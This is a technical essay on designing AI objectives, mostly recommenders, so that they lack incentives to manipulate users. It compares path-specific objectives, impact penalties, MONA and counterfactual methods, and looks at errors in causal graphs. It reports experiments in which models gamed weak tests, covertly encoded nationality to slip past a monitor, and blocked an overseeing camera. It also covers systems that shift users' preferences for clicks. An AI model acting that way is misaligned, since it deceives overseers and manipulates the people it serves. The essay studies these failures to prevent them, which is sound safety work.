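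An impact penalty compares what the agent does to people with what would have happened without it, and subtracts something from the reward for the difference. For a recommender, the score might be

clicks − λ × d(O, O(a₀))

where O is the user's real opinions, O(a₀) is the opinions they would have had under a default action, d is a measure of distance and λ is the strength of the penalty.

The twin graph shows how this differs from a path-specific objective. With the penalty, the user's real opinions in one copy of the graph and their hypothetical opinions in the other both affect the agent's score. A path still runs from the posts through the real opinions to the score, so the agent still has an instrumental control incentive over those opinions, now to keep them close to the hypothetical ones. With a path-specific objective, only the hypothetical opinions affect the score, so the agent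 has no incentive to control the real ones.

Suppose a recommender has shown someone a bread recipe, and they have taken up baking, which they would not have done otherwise. It can now show them an ordinary post, which they click 5 times in 10, or an article about how tedious baking is, which they click 3 times in 10 and which puts them off the hobby. If the penalty for the new hobby is 0.4, a penalised agent scores the ordinary post 0.1 and the article 0.3, because the article ends the hobby and so avoids the penalty. It therefore shows the article. A path-specific agent uses the click rates of people without the hobby. If those rates are the same, it scores the ordinary post 0.5 and the article 0.3, so it shows the ordinary post.

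Krakovna and colleagues designed their reward for future tasks to avoid similar interference. For each future task, the agent gets an extra reward of γ^max(n, n′), where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, n is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's present state, and n′ is the number from the state the baseline would have reached. Only the larger number counts, so the agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been under the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance events, an agent with only this extra reward can't do better than by following the baseline.

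That proof covers an agent with no other task. An agent with a task may still gain by undoing its own changes. This is useful if it left a door open, but less desirable if it led someone to take up a new hobby. However, like a limit on influence, an impact penalty discourages side effects on people's preferences.

### Planning one step at a time

All the designs so far require someone to say which part of the world needs protection. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead limit how far ahead the agent's training rewards it for planning. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximises

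rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happens afterwards.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path runs from each action through later states to later rewards. MONA leaves those later rewards out of the current action's utility, so the agent has no incentive to control any state after the current step. A recommender trained this way wouldn't gain from changing users today so that they click more next month. It would gain from showing a post that changed them only if the overseer approved of the post.

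Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. The researchers trained ten models with each method.

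The second setting is closer to deceiving a supervisor. A model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By construction, the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, but the sign of their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

The model with ordinary training scored higher than it could have without using nationality, while its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on the applicant's nationality. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues changed only the nationality on an application, this model did much worse. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

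In the third setting, an agent pushed boxes into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed in both. The MONA agent, which looked one step ahead, didn't block the camera. With errors added to the overseer's forecasts, the agent had to plan further ahead to do well, but even with large errors there was some planning horizon at which it did well without blocking the camera.

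A variant of the loan experiment showed that the ban on using outcomes matters. It set the approval for each rewritten application by giving the application to a frozen decision-maker and scoring the decision, and the model again learned to reveal nationality through its tone. Basing a recommender's approval on users' later clicks would probably have the same effect, because it would reward posts that changed users in profitable ways.

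MONA doesn't remove the incentive to influence the overseer within a single step, because a path still runs from the action through the present state to the approval. An action that misleads the overseer gets a higher reward immediately, without a longer plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA therefore can't stop a chatbot from telling people what they want to hear.

The apple-collecting agents showed the same weakness. Those trained on approval of their own actions didn't seek out the feedback blocks, but when they came across one on their way to the apples, they moved it. Decoupling removed most of this tampering, so it might be useful to add to MONA where influence raises all ratings equally.

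The protection also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole conversation, the agent can gain from everything it does to the overseer during that conversation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues recommend steps that the overseer can evaluate accurately and that are too small to do unacceptable harm.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. The MONA paper gives the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which baffled experts at first but turned out to be brilliant. The paper proves that MONA can still improve on an expert. If the approval for each action equals the reward the expert could expect to earn afterwards, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The paper, from 2025, describes MONA as probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposes it for more capable ones.

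A path-specific agent can make long plans if they work through approved paths, and it has no incentive to change protected opinions even within one step. But the designer has to identify those opinions and draw the graph correctly. MONA requires neither, and it removes the agent's incentive to make long-range plans that change things the designer never thought to protect.

| Design | What takes a hypothetical value | Where the value comes from | Incentive removed | Incentive that remains |
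|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a channel | State of the channel | The agent's own policy | Changing the channel | Gaining by any other route |
| Decoupled approval | The action behind each rating | A second draw from the agent's policy | Raising all ratings equally | Raising the rating of a particular action |
| Counterfactual reward | Reward function | A safe policy | Changing the reward function | Finding out what it would have been |
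| Uninfluenceable learning | The goal being learned | Facts about the environment, or a default policy | Steering what the agent learns | Learning faster, perhaps by harmful means |
| Counterfactual oracle | How people respond to the answer | Occasions when nobody reads it | Making a forecast come true by publishing it | Predicting a world without the forecast |
| Impact penalty | Preferences used for comparison | A default policy | Changes that gain less than the penalty | Holding preferences at the baseline |
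| MONA | Later consequences of the action | An overseer's forecast | Plans that pay off after the current step | Misleading the overseer now |
| Path-specific objective | Preferences throughout the calculation | A baseline policy, rule or fixed state | Changing those preferences | Gaining by any approved path |

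## Influence that remains when the incentive is gone

A path-specific agent neither gains nor loses by changing people's preferences, because its score uses their baseline preferences. A post that would harm users therefore scores the same as a harmless post of equal appeal, and the agent picks the harmful post if it is slightly more appealing.

This can happen in the earlier example of items a and b, where the chance of a click was 0.2 + 0.3S + 0.4Z. The operator approved of clicks won through article quality (S) but not through hardened taste (Z), which the score keeps at its default chance of 0.2. Suppose the catalogue also contains item c, which is slightly better than b and hardens even more tastes than a:

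| Item | Chance that S = 1 | Chance that Z = 1 | Click rate | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| b | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.845 | 0.565 |

The path-specific agent picks item c, which scores 0.015 higher than b but leaves 90% of users with a hardened taste instead of 20%. An agent trained on clicks would also pick c, so the objective makes no difference here. The objective kept users away from item a only because that article was worse. Many operators would give up 0.015 to spare 70 in every 100 users a hardened taste, but the agent can't make that trade because its score has no term for what happens to real users' tastes.

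How often this happens depends on whether good articles also tend to harden tastes. If quality and hardening are unrelated across the catalogue, an agent that looks for quality will harden tastes about as much as one that picks at random. If better articles tend to harden tastes more, an agent that is better at finding them will do more harm. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user for whom the most interesting content, given their current beliefs, is also the content that would radicalise them.

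### When side effects are harmless

An indifferent agent is therefore safe only if the delicate state is stable, so that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. In their parallel from computer security, making people type out a full command before a program deletes their files prevents accidents but does not stop an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit states with this kind of protection because they remove the agent's incentive to manipulate the state but not the risk of accidental side effects.

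The comparison with fumbling may understate the risk from a recommender, because training has made it good at finding posts that interest people. If those posts also tend to be harmful, the recommender will keep causing harm as a side effect of choosing what interests people.

One example is enough to show that a state is unstable. On the simulated news site, even a random choice of articles made users' interests drift. Proving stability is much harder, because the proof would have to cover everything that an agent without the incentive might do. No manipulable state is stable under all such behaviour, since an indifferent agent could happen to choose the same posts as a manipulator. A designer can only claim that a state is stable under some range of behaviour, and Farquhar and colleagues call this claim contingent, empirical and a matter of degree. The claim can also become outdated. Tests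 run with items a and b, before item c was added to the catalogue, would have suggested that the path-specific agent was harmless.

Farquhar and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume stability for things a designer can isolate, such as the code that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. Their argument about political preferences is that most people hear from many sides and can think critically about what they hear. It is weaker where a single program picks most of what someone reads. Some parts of a person's politics may also be more stable than others. In the field experiment on X, opinions on current issues shifted but party identity did not.

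### The impact incentive

The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately leaves out side effects. Carey added a concept that includes them, the impact incentive, in an enlarged version of *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. It compares what happens to a variable W under the agent's policy with what would have happened under a baseline policy π₀. The agent has an impact incentive over W if, for every optimal policy π,

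E[δ(W(π), W(π₀))] > k

where δ measures the distance between two values of W, and k is a threshold above zero. For users' tastes, let δ be 1 if a user's taste differs from what it would have been under the default item, and 0 if it doesn't. Item c hardens 90% of users and the default 20%, so at least 70% of users end up with a different taste. Since c is the only optimal choice, the path-specific agent has an impact incentive over taste for any threshold below 0.7. The word "incentive" may mislead here, because the agent gets nothing out of the change. It means only that the agent can't do its job optimally without causing the change.

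The graphical criteria differ in the same way. An instrumental control incentive requires a single path from the decision through W to utility. For an impact incentive, separate paths from the decision to W and to utility are enough. Carey's proof uses a model in which the decision is 0 or 1, and both W and the utility equal it. The optimal decision is 1, so if the baseline decision is 0, optimal behaviour changes W even though W contributes nothing to the utility.

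A path-specific objective cuts the link between users' real opinions and the agent's utility, but posts still affect both. The diagram therefore rules out the instrumental control incentive but allows the impact incentive. To rule out both incentives, the designer would have to stop posts from affecting opinions or make the utility independent of the posts, which would leave the recommender with nothing to learn. The shape of the diagram alone therefore can't guarantee that a useful recommender won't change people, so the designer has to find out how strong the effects are.

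The line between an incentive and a side effect can also depend on how we draw the diagram. Carey gives an example he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learning program takes the action with the highest estimated reward. If we treat the whole program as an agent that pursues reward, it has an instrumental control incentive over the next state of the world, because that state affects the reward. But we could also treat only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate as the agent. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends on the present state and the action, so its effect on the next state is a side effect. The program does the same thing in both cases, and its side effects may be finely tuned to bring reward.

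So a designer who calls an influence a side effect still has to check whether the program's estimates include the gains from changing users.

### What indifference prevents

Indifference does protect people from some kinds of influence, as an example from a commenter on *Counterfactual control incentives* shows. A recommender chooses five posts to suggest one at a time. After each suggestion, the user either clicks on the post or leaves the site. The user clicks on a post about cats half the time. They click on the first panda post only 40% of the time, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every panda post after that.

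| Five suggestions | Average clicks | Average clicks with tastes unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| All cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An agent trained on clicks suggests pandas. The path-specific agent calculates as if the first panda post had no effect on the user's taste, so it suggests cats and gets less than half the clicks it could have. The commenter calls this a kind of myopia, in which the agent underinvests in changing people's opinions.

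"Underinvests" fits because the first panda post is an investment. It gets fewer clicks than a cat post would, and it leads to more clicks later only because the user changes. A path-specific agent never accepts that initial loss, since the later gain doesn't count toward its objective. This removes a lot of the danger from a capable agent, which might otherwise search through many possible changes in people for the one that most increases its reward. Compulsive habits could well rank near the top.

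But the protection ends when the agent can influence the user without giving up clicks. If users clicked on a first panda post 51% of the time, the path-specific agent would suggest five panda posts because they were slightly more popular, and the user would become just as fond of pandas. Item c beats item b in the same way. A footnote to *Counterfactual control incentives* makes the general point that this type of objective often still allows bad policies and removes only part of the incentive towards them.

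Indifference can even remove an incentive that protects people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe users who click more on clickbait at first but then lose trust in the site's recommendations. As an invented example, suppose trusting users click on 6 in 10 clickbait posts and 5 in 10 news posts, but after a single clickbait post they lose trust and click on 2 in 10 posts of either kind. Over ten posts, news gets 5 clicks on average and clickbait gets 2.4. An ordinary agent that plans ahead will avoid clickbait, at least until the last post, because it has an incentive to keep users' trust. If the designer treats trust as delicate, the path-specific agent plans as if users stay trusting, so it expects 6 clicks from clickbait and shows it from the start.

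The designer could fix this by treating trust as robust, as Farquhar and colleagues do with loyalty. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that YouTube explored training its recommender to look further ahead partly to avoid clickbait. A designer who blocks a path should therefore check whether the ordinary agent was using it to harm people or to avoid harming them.

### The reluctant poet

Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that an agent can lead a person to abandon their original preferences even when it judges everything by those preferences. They adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man, also called Derek, wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to start, and once he lives as a poet, he will hate it.

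In the paper, once Derek has become a poet, he scores each further step of that life at −10. Suppose that he originally scored each day as a poet at 10 and any other day at 0, and that his preferences change after the first day. By his original preferences, ten days as a poet total 100, so the assistant encourages him. But his own feelings on each day add up to 10 − 90 = −80, and this total falls by another 10 for each extra day the assistant keeps him writing.

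Using the preferences Derek would have developed without the assistant doesn't help, because he would have kept his ambition and never acted on it. This baseline therefore gives the same scores as his original preferences.

A path-specific objective doesn't prevent this either, if the designer treats Derek's preferences as delicate and his career as robust. The assistant gains nothing from his dislike of poetry, which is a side effect of the life it encouraged. Whether it keeps encouraging him depends on the baseline. If the assistant always uses the preferences Derek had at the start, it will keep encouraging him for as long as he writes. If it updates the baseline to his present preferences at each step, it will stop after the first day. But if giving up poetry revived his ambition, the assistant would encourage him again.

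In another example from the paper, a path-specific objective does better than scoring outcomes by a person's original preferences. A man drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he will then drink two. This raises his score under his original preferences from −1 to 0, so a system that maximises that score will frighten him. Once anxious, he scores the same outcome at −5.

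A path-specific agent would leave the man alone. It keeps his target at two both when it predicts how much he will drink and when it scores the result, so it predicts that he will drink one unit whatever it says. His case differs from Derek's because he drinks more as a result of his new preferences, whereas Derek already wants to be a poet and his preferences change only after he becomes one. A designer could also treat Derek's motivation as delicate, but then the assistant would have no reason to encourage anyone to do anything.

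It isn't obvious that the assistant wrongs Derek, who knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think it seems undesirable to keep someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal they no longer have. One could accept the assistant's first push and still object that it never stops pushing.

### Feedback loops

In an echo chamber, people see more and more of the views they already hold, which strengthens those views and leads the recommender to show them more of the same. Indifference does little to stop such loops, because the recommender can reinforce them without losing clicks.

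Suppose a user clicks on political posts with probability p and on cooking posts with probability 1 − p. Each political post closes a tenth of the gap between p and 1, and each cooking post lowers p by a tenth of its value. The user starts with a slight preference for politics, at p = 0.55. An agent trained on clicks keeps showing political posts. The first raises p to 0.595, and p reaches 0.84 after ten posts and about 0.95 after twenty.

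A path-specific agent does exactly the same, whichever baseline the designer chooses:

- With preferences frozen at the start, political posts always score 0.55 and cooking posts 0.45.
- With preferences updated at every step, political posts have a growing lead.
- With a random feed as the baseline, p would drift down towards 0.5 on average but never quite reach it, so political posts stay slightly ahead.

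A user who started at 0.45 would become equally devoted to cooking. The agent is indifferent to which topic wins, but the user's interests still narrow. The post that users like best now is also the one that would change them to the agent's advantage, so the agent never has to choose between the two.

The simulated news site worked in much the same way. The commenter who proposed the panda example points out that the catalogue can also make influence unavoidable, because if every available post changes people's opinions, the agent will change them whichever post it shows. The commenter concludes that the method may suppress cycles of opinion change that serve to increase clicks, but in many cases not fully.

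Farquhar and colleagues suggest using path-specific agents to study side effects of this kind. In a simulation, a designer could train one agent on clicks and another on the path-specific objective. If both agents changed users by the same amount, as they would in this example, removing the incentive would be the wrong remedy.

### Adding a penalty or a limit

One fix is to keep the path-specific score and subtract a penalty for changes in users' real tastes. For items b and c, a small penalty is enough. Item c hardens 70 percentage points more users than the default does, so the agent prefers b once the penalty exceeds about 0.02 per unit of hardening (0.015 / 0.7).

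However, as Carey observes, an impact penalty brings back an instrumental control incentive over the variable the designer wanted to protect. Suppose the agent picks two items for each visit, and the designer subtracts 0.1 times the rise in the share of hardened users, measured at the end of the visit. The second item can be an ordinary article, which scores 0.50 and leaves tastes unchanged, or an article that mocks people with hardened tastes, which scores 0.49 and brings the hardened share back to 20%.

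| Items shown | Path-specific score | Users hardened at the end | Score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, then ordinary | 1.065 | 90% | 0.995 |
| c, then mocking | 1.055 | 20% | 1.055 |
| b, then ordinary | 1.050 | 20% | 1.050 |

With the penalty, the agent still shows c, but follows it with the mocking article instead of the ordinary one because of the mocking article's effect on users' tastes. A strict limit of 30% hardened users at the end of a visit has the same result, since the agent does best by hardening users' tastes and then undoing the change. Applying the penalty after every item would make b the better choice here, but the agent would still have an incentive to control tastes.

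A designer could avoid this by removing, before the agent chooses, any items that harden too many tastes. The agent can't affect which items are removed, so it gains no new incentive. But a filter that checks items one at a time won't catch a feedback loop. In the echo chamber example, no political post raises p by more than 0.045, so all would pass a limit of 0.05 per post. A limit on the total drift would catch the loop, and the agent would then show some cooking posts just to keep p within bounds. Few users would object to an occasional recipe, but the limit would also hold back someone who had decided to learn more about politics.

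Nobody can observe how far each user's opinions have moved from what they would have been under the baseline policy, so Carey suggests comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies. An experiment can make this comparison, but like other comparisons of whole populations, it misses individual changes that cancel out.

Carey recommends choosing between the methods based on what the designer is worried about. A path-specific objective is appropriate if the recommender might manipulate people on purpose, and it leaves users free to discover new interests. An impact penalty is better if the designer has a clear idea of how a variable should behave and wants to prevent any drift from it, whatever the cause. Carey's example is political extremism that comes from politically motivated content creators rather than the recommender's incentives. An indifferent recommender would pass their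 content on whenever it was popular enough, but the designer may want one that actively suppresses it.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for states where nobody can say what good behaviour would look like, but a designer might still be able to say this for a small part of such a state. For example, an operator could penalise a rise in support for political violence and use a path-specific objective for the rest of users' opinions. The recommender would then have an incentive to influence people's views on violence, and the operator would have to defend that choice openly.

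## Errors in the causal graph and unmodelled channels

The proof that a path-specific agent has no incentive to change people's preferences applies to the graph the designer drew. If that graph is wrong, the agent may still score higher by changing people. Farquhar and colleagues list this among the obstacles to using their method. The designer must choose the graph's variables as well as its arrows, and it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables.

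A designer can miss a path, label a delicate variable as robust, overlook a common cause of two variables, or rely on a variable that nobody can measure accurately. Any of these mistakes can undo the protection in the earlier example of items a and b. In that example, the chance of a click was R = 0.2 + 0.3S + 0.4Z, where S is article quality and Z is hardened taste, and the operator approved of clicks won through S but not through Z. Item a hardens the tastes of 80% of users, while item b and the default each harden the tastes of 20%.

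| Graph or data behind the calculation | Item a's path-specific score |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.46 |
| Misses a path that carries half of taste's effect | 0.58 |
| Labels taste as robust | 0.70 |
| Omits a common cause of taste and clicks | 0.70 |
| Uses a questionnaire about taste that is wrong one time in ten | 0.57 |

Item b scores 0.55 throughout, so the agent picks item a in every case except the first.

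### A channel that the designer missed

Suppose users can follow topics on the site. Users with hardened tastes follow their topic and the others don't, so following (F) is an exact copy of taste. The site sends notifications about followed topics, and half of taste's effect on clicks comes through them:

R = 0.2 + 0.3S + 0.2Z + 0.2F

Since F always equals Z, real click rates are unchanged. The designer thinks of following as an ordinary feature of the site, approves it, and draws an arrow to it from the item but not from taste. The calculation keeps taste at its default while F responds to the item. Item a scores 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.58, so the manipulative item again scores highest. If notifications carried some other share f of taste's effect, item a would score 0.46 + 0.24f, which is higher than item b's score when f exceeds 0.375.

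If the graph had an arrow from taste to F, the calculation would compute F from the default taste, and item a's score would drop back to 0.46. The designer could detect the missing arrow from the logs, because a graph without it implies that, among users who saw the same item, following a topic is independent of taste, but in the logs the two would match perfectly.

But a designer can run this check only on variables already in the graph. Koen Holtman, the commenter who proposed the panda example, points out that a chain of arrows through a variable can always be redrawn as a single arrow, and a single arrow as a chain. The arrow from items to clicks therefore stands for every route that the designer hasn't named, and the objective permits all of them by default.

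### Wrong labels and hidden causes

If the designer wrongly labels taste as robust, item a's score is its click rate of 0.70. No data can reveal this mistake, because the graph and its equations are correct and only the ethical judgement is wrong.

A hidden common cause makes the score wrong even when the labels are right. Suppose that 80% of users are casual and 20% are keen. Keen users click on item a 70% of the time whatever their taste. Casual users click on it 30% of the time, or 70% if their taste has hardened. Item a hardens every casual user, the default hardens a quarter of them, and neither affects keen users. With tastes as under the default, the click rate for item a would be

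0.2 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46

where the three terms are for hardened casual users, unhardened casual users and keen users. But the operator's logs don't record who is casual. They show that hardened and unhardened users click on item a equally often, 70% of the time. Taste appears to have no effect, so the mediation formula gives item a 0.70, even if the operator assigned items at random.

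The error can also be in the opposite direction. If the keen users were the ones whose tastes hardened, the effect of taste estimated from the logs would be too large, and the agent might avoid a good item.

### Measuring tastes and beliefs

Clicks can be counted, but Farquhar and colleagues note that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe. Suppose the operator asks users about their tastes, and the questionnaire classifies nine users in ten correctly, with errors that are unrelated to anything else. Among users who saw item a, it labels 26% as unhardened, but almost a third of these have in fact hardened. Their clicks raise the rate for the "unhardened" group from 38% to 50%. The rate for the "hardened" group is 77%. The questionnaire labels 74% of users as unhardened under the default, so item a scores

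0.74 × 0.50 + 0.26 × 0.77 = 0.57

This is enough to beat item b. The calculation holds the questionnaire's answers at their default, but the real tastes behind those answers can still differ, and the agent gets credit for some of that difference. If the questionnaire were right 95% of the time, item a would score 0.52 and lose to item b.

Errors of this kind also make results look more certain than they are. Wu and colleagues simulated studies with a hidden variable and analysed them treating an imperfect measurement of it as the variable itself. The resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 21% to 34% of the time. Intervals from their own method, which combines two measurements, did so 92% to 93% of the time.

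That method requires two measurements that are related only through the treatment, background characteristics and the hidden variable. The treatment must not affect one of them except through the hidden variable, and the other must not itself affect the outcome. If the hidden variable is users' taste, an operator might try their choices on an unrelated site and their answers to a survey. Nobody can check these conditions directly, because they involve the hidden variable. In Wu and colleagues' study, the hidden variable was a recanting witness. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) uses pairs of measurements in a similar way when the treatment changes the hidden variable. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) does so when the hidden variable is a common cause of the treatment, the mediators and the outcome.

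A recommender also needs an estimate of each user's opinions from before it influenced them. Holtman doubts that this can be worked out from a single user's clicks. An operator would have to pool data from many users, for instance by sorting them into interest groups, which makes it hard to tell original opinions from influenced ones. Carey and colleagues suggested training only on users who have seen a single post, which would keep the two apart, but Holtman warns that this would leave far less data and might make the recommender much worse.

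### The sword and the mace

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman argue that the method can fail even when the designer has measured the right variables. Their example is a mobile game that matches each new player with an opponent. If a skilled opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the new player may credit the weapon for the win and buy it. To stop the matchmaking program from exploiting this, the designer scores each match as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

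In one version, the opponent has either a plain longsword or a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. Either way, the player learns that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword distorts the player's ranking. With the original ranking restored, the program predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so the incentive to show the player the flashy sword disappears.

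In the other version, the expensive weapon is a mace. It is also no better than the longsword, but players use it differently, so someone who loses to a mace learns something about fighting with maces. The opponent's weapon now changes both the player's ranking and their knowledge of the game. With invented prices of $5 for the longsword and $20 for the mace, the possibilities are:

| Opponent's weapon | Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | Purchase in the logs | Prediction from ranking | Prediction from knowledge |
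|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Accurate | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Mace | Maces | Overrates the mace | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Mace | Maces | Accurate | Never occurs | $5 | $20 |

To score the mace, the program needs the last row, which describes a situation no player is ever in. The program could learn that purchases depend on players' rankings or that they depend on players' knowledge, and both models fit the logs perfectly. The mace has no advantage under the rankings model, but under the knowledge model, restoring the original ranking changes nothing, so the program keeps matching new players with mace-wielding opponents.

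This violates positivity because accurate rankings occur after a match against a longsword but never after one against a mace. The followed topics in the earlier example have the same problem. F always equals taste, so no log could show how much of the effect comes from each, and item a's score could be anything from 0.46 to 0.70.

The problem is only slightly smaller if the missing combination is rare instead of impossible. Suppose one player in a thousand keeps an accurate ranking after losing to a mace. The formula then has to count each of these players a thousand times to reproduce the rankings that players have after facing a longsword. Armstrong and Gorman imagine that such a player might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then choose everyone's opponents based on what artists buy.

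In a follow-up, *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* (2021), Armstrong explains that the earlier argument assumed an "evidential" counterfactual, in which the program treats the accurate ranking as a fact to be explained and infers that the player must be unusual. A path-specific objective uses a causal counterfactual, which gives the accurate ranking to every player, so the definition does not single out artists. Artists matter again when the designer estimates the score from logs, because they are the only logged players with the right combination of values. An eye for design is then a hidden common cause of rankings and purchases.

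Armstrong adds that causal counterfactuals depend on the direction of the arrows, which is sometimes debatable. Players may overrate the mace because they have practised with it, or they may practise with it because they overrate it. In the second case, restoring the original ranking should also change what the player knows.

### Replies to Armstrong and Gorman

Tom Everitt, who had defined the incentive with Carey and colleagues, agreed that an agent can influence a variable without having an incentive to control it, especially if the variable and the agent's utility are statistically related. He said the concept was meant to capture only the agent's instrumental goals. He and his colleagues had renamed it from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than Everitt's reply suggested, because an agent could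 learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Everitt is right that, under the definition, the program gains nothing by misleading players if purchases depend on rankings and its model reflects this. But Armstrong is right about what a trained program may do. If the model is instead based on knowledge, the program picks the mace for an extra $15 that actually comes from players' false beliefs. Calling those beliefs a side effect would be misleading, because the program would have no reason to pick the mace if false beliefs hadn't led earlier players to buy it.

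Farquhar and colleagues relate Armstrong and Gorman's argument to stability, the question of whether influence is harmless when the score does not reward it. This framing fits item c, which really was a better article but also hardened tastes. In the mace example the score is wrong, so the designer needs better evidence about why players buy things.

Armstrong and Gorman overstate the problem when they say that shared information will generally undermine the method. Suppose a fifth of players kept accurate rankings after losing to a mace, for reasons unrelated to what they buy. Rankings and knowledge would still be closely correlated, but one could learn from a large enough log what such players buy. They accept that a program with enough data could estimate this, but expect its errors to favour the actions that were most profitable before. This worry is reasonable when data are scarce, though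 it doesn't follow from the correlation alone.

Holtman replied by redrawing the graph. He added an arrow relating knowledge and rankings, and a direct arrow from the choice of opponent to purchases, because opponents can affect spending in other ways. An opponent who steals a player's possessions, for instance, forces the player to buy replacements. He then applied the same construction to knowledge as well as rankings, so that the program scores each match as if the player's ranking and knowledge were both unchanged. The mace in the table would then be worth $5, whichever model the program had learned.

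This closes the channel, but the program no longer gets credit for teaching anyone to play. Holtman acknowledges that each further variable treated this way makes the program less able to increase purchases, and that a designer who did this to enough variables might as well choose opponents at random.

Holding too many variables at their defaults can harm users as well as the company. In the click example, holding followed topics at their default along with taste brings item a's score back to 0.46 and loses nothing of value. If the operator also held article quality at its default, both items would score 0.43 and the agent would have no reason to prefer item b. Choosing between them at random would leave half of users with hardened tastes, compared with 20% if the agent always chose item b.

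The game company could instead try to create the missing combination by teaching some randomly chosen players to use a mace in a tutorial, without a defeat that makes the weapon look powerful, and checking that their rankings stay accurate. If those players still bought the longsword, the company would know that knowledge of maces wasn't what made players buy them.

### Learning the graph from data

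Better data can't always show which graph is right. *Agent Incentives* gives pairs of diagrams that predict the same data whatever policy the agent follows, but imply different incentives. Only the diagram with the full causal structure gets the incentives right. So an operator might be unable to tell such diagrams apart even after trying every possible recommender.

Padh, Li and colleagues review further problems with causal discovery algorithms in *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (2025; a DAG is a causal graph). One common type of algorithm tests which variables are independent once others are known. Several graphs usually imply the same independences, so the algorithm returns a set of graphs. This set can also depend on the order in which the researcher lists the variables. Other algorithms pick a single graph by making untestable assumptions about the equations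 relating the variables.

Padh and colleagues suggest that researchers list only the arrows they are sure about, then compute the lowest and highest effect over every graph that fits. They tested this on records of 747 children with low birth weight, some of whom had received home visits from specialists. The test scores were simulated, so the true effect of the visits was known to be 4.7 points. The method gave a range of 2.4 to 7.2 points.

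An operator could do the same by hand for the followed topics. Item a scores 0.46 if taste determines what users follow and 0.58 if the item determines it directly. Item b scores 0.55 in both cases, so the better item depends on which graph is correct. An operator who judged each item by its lowest score would choose item b.

Leaving out a real arrow is usually a worse mistake than adding a false one, because a missing arrow can produce bounds that exclude the true effect. In a test in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), two false arrows widened the bounds on an effect from [0.01, 0.41] to [−0.35, 0.67]. The wider range was less useful, but it still contained the correct one. For a path-specific objective, though, extra arrows can also cause problems by turning more variables into recanting witnesses.

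Both of these methods deal with the total effect of an action. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) bounds the share of people a treatment harms through each path, but it assumes the graph is correct. None of the three methods gives bounds on a path-specific effect when the graph is in doubt.

### Allowing for hidden causes

An operator who suspects a hidden common cause can at least work out how much difference it might make. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, assume that treatments are random and limit the error in each average that enters the mediation formula. The error is at most

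√(v(γ − 1))

Here v is the variance in expected outcomes between kinds of people if they all had the same value of the mediator, and γ is the largest factor by which any kind of person is overrepresented among those who actually have that value.

Take the casual and keen users again. Keen users are 20% of those who saw item a but 100% of those whose tastes stayed unhardened, so γ is 5. If nobody's taste hardened, casual users would click 30% of the time and keen users 70%, which gives a variance of 0.0256. The limit is therefore √(0.0256 × 4) = 0.32. The actual error is just as large. The logs give a click rate of 70% for unhardened users, but if everyone were unhardened, the rate would be 38%. (A similar error for users who saw the default item is only 0.02 here.)

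In practice the operator can't see who is keen, so they have to assume values for both v and γ. Ohnishi and Li suggest basing v on how much outcomes vary among people who otherwise look alike. An operator who assumed that no kind of user could be more than twice as common as expected would set the limit at 0.16 and trust the result too much.

*MediPFN* (2026) calculates how large the bias would have to be to overturn the conclusion. In the example with casual and keen users, item a's estimated lead over item b is 0.15, so choosing item a is wrong if its score is too high by more than 0.15. The score is too high by 0.24, so the choice is wrong.

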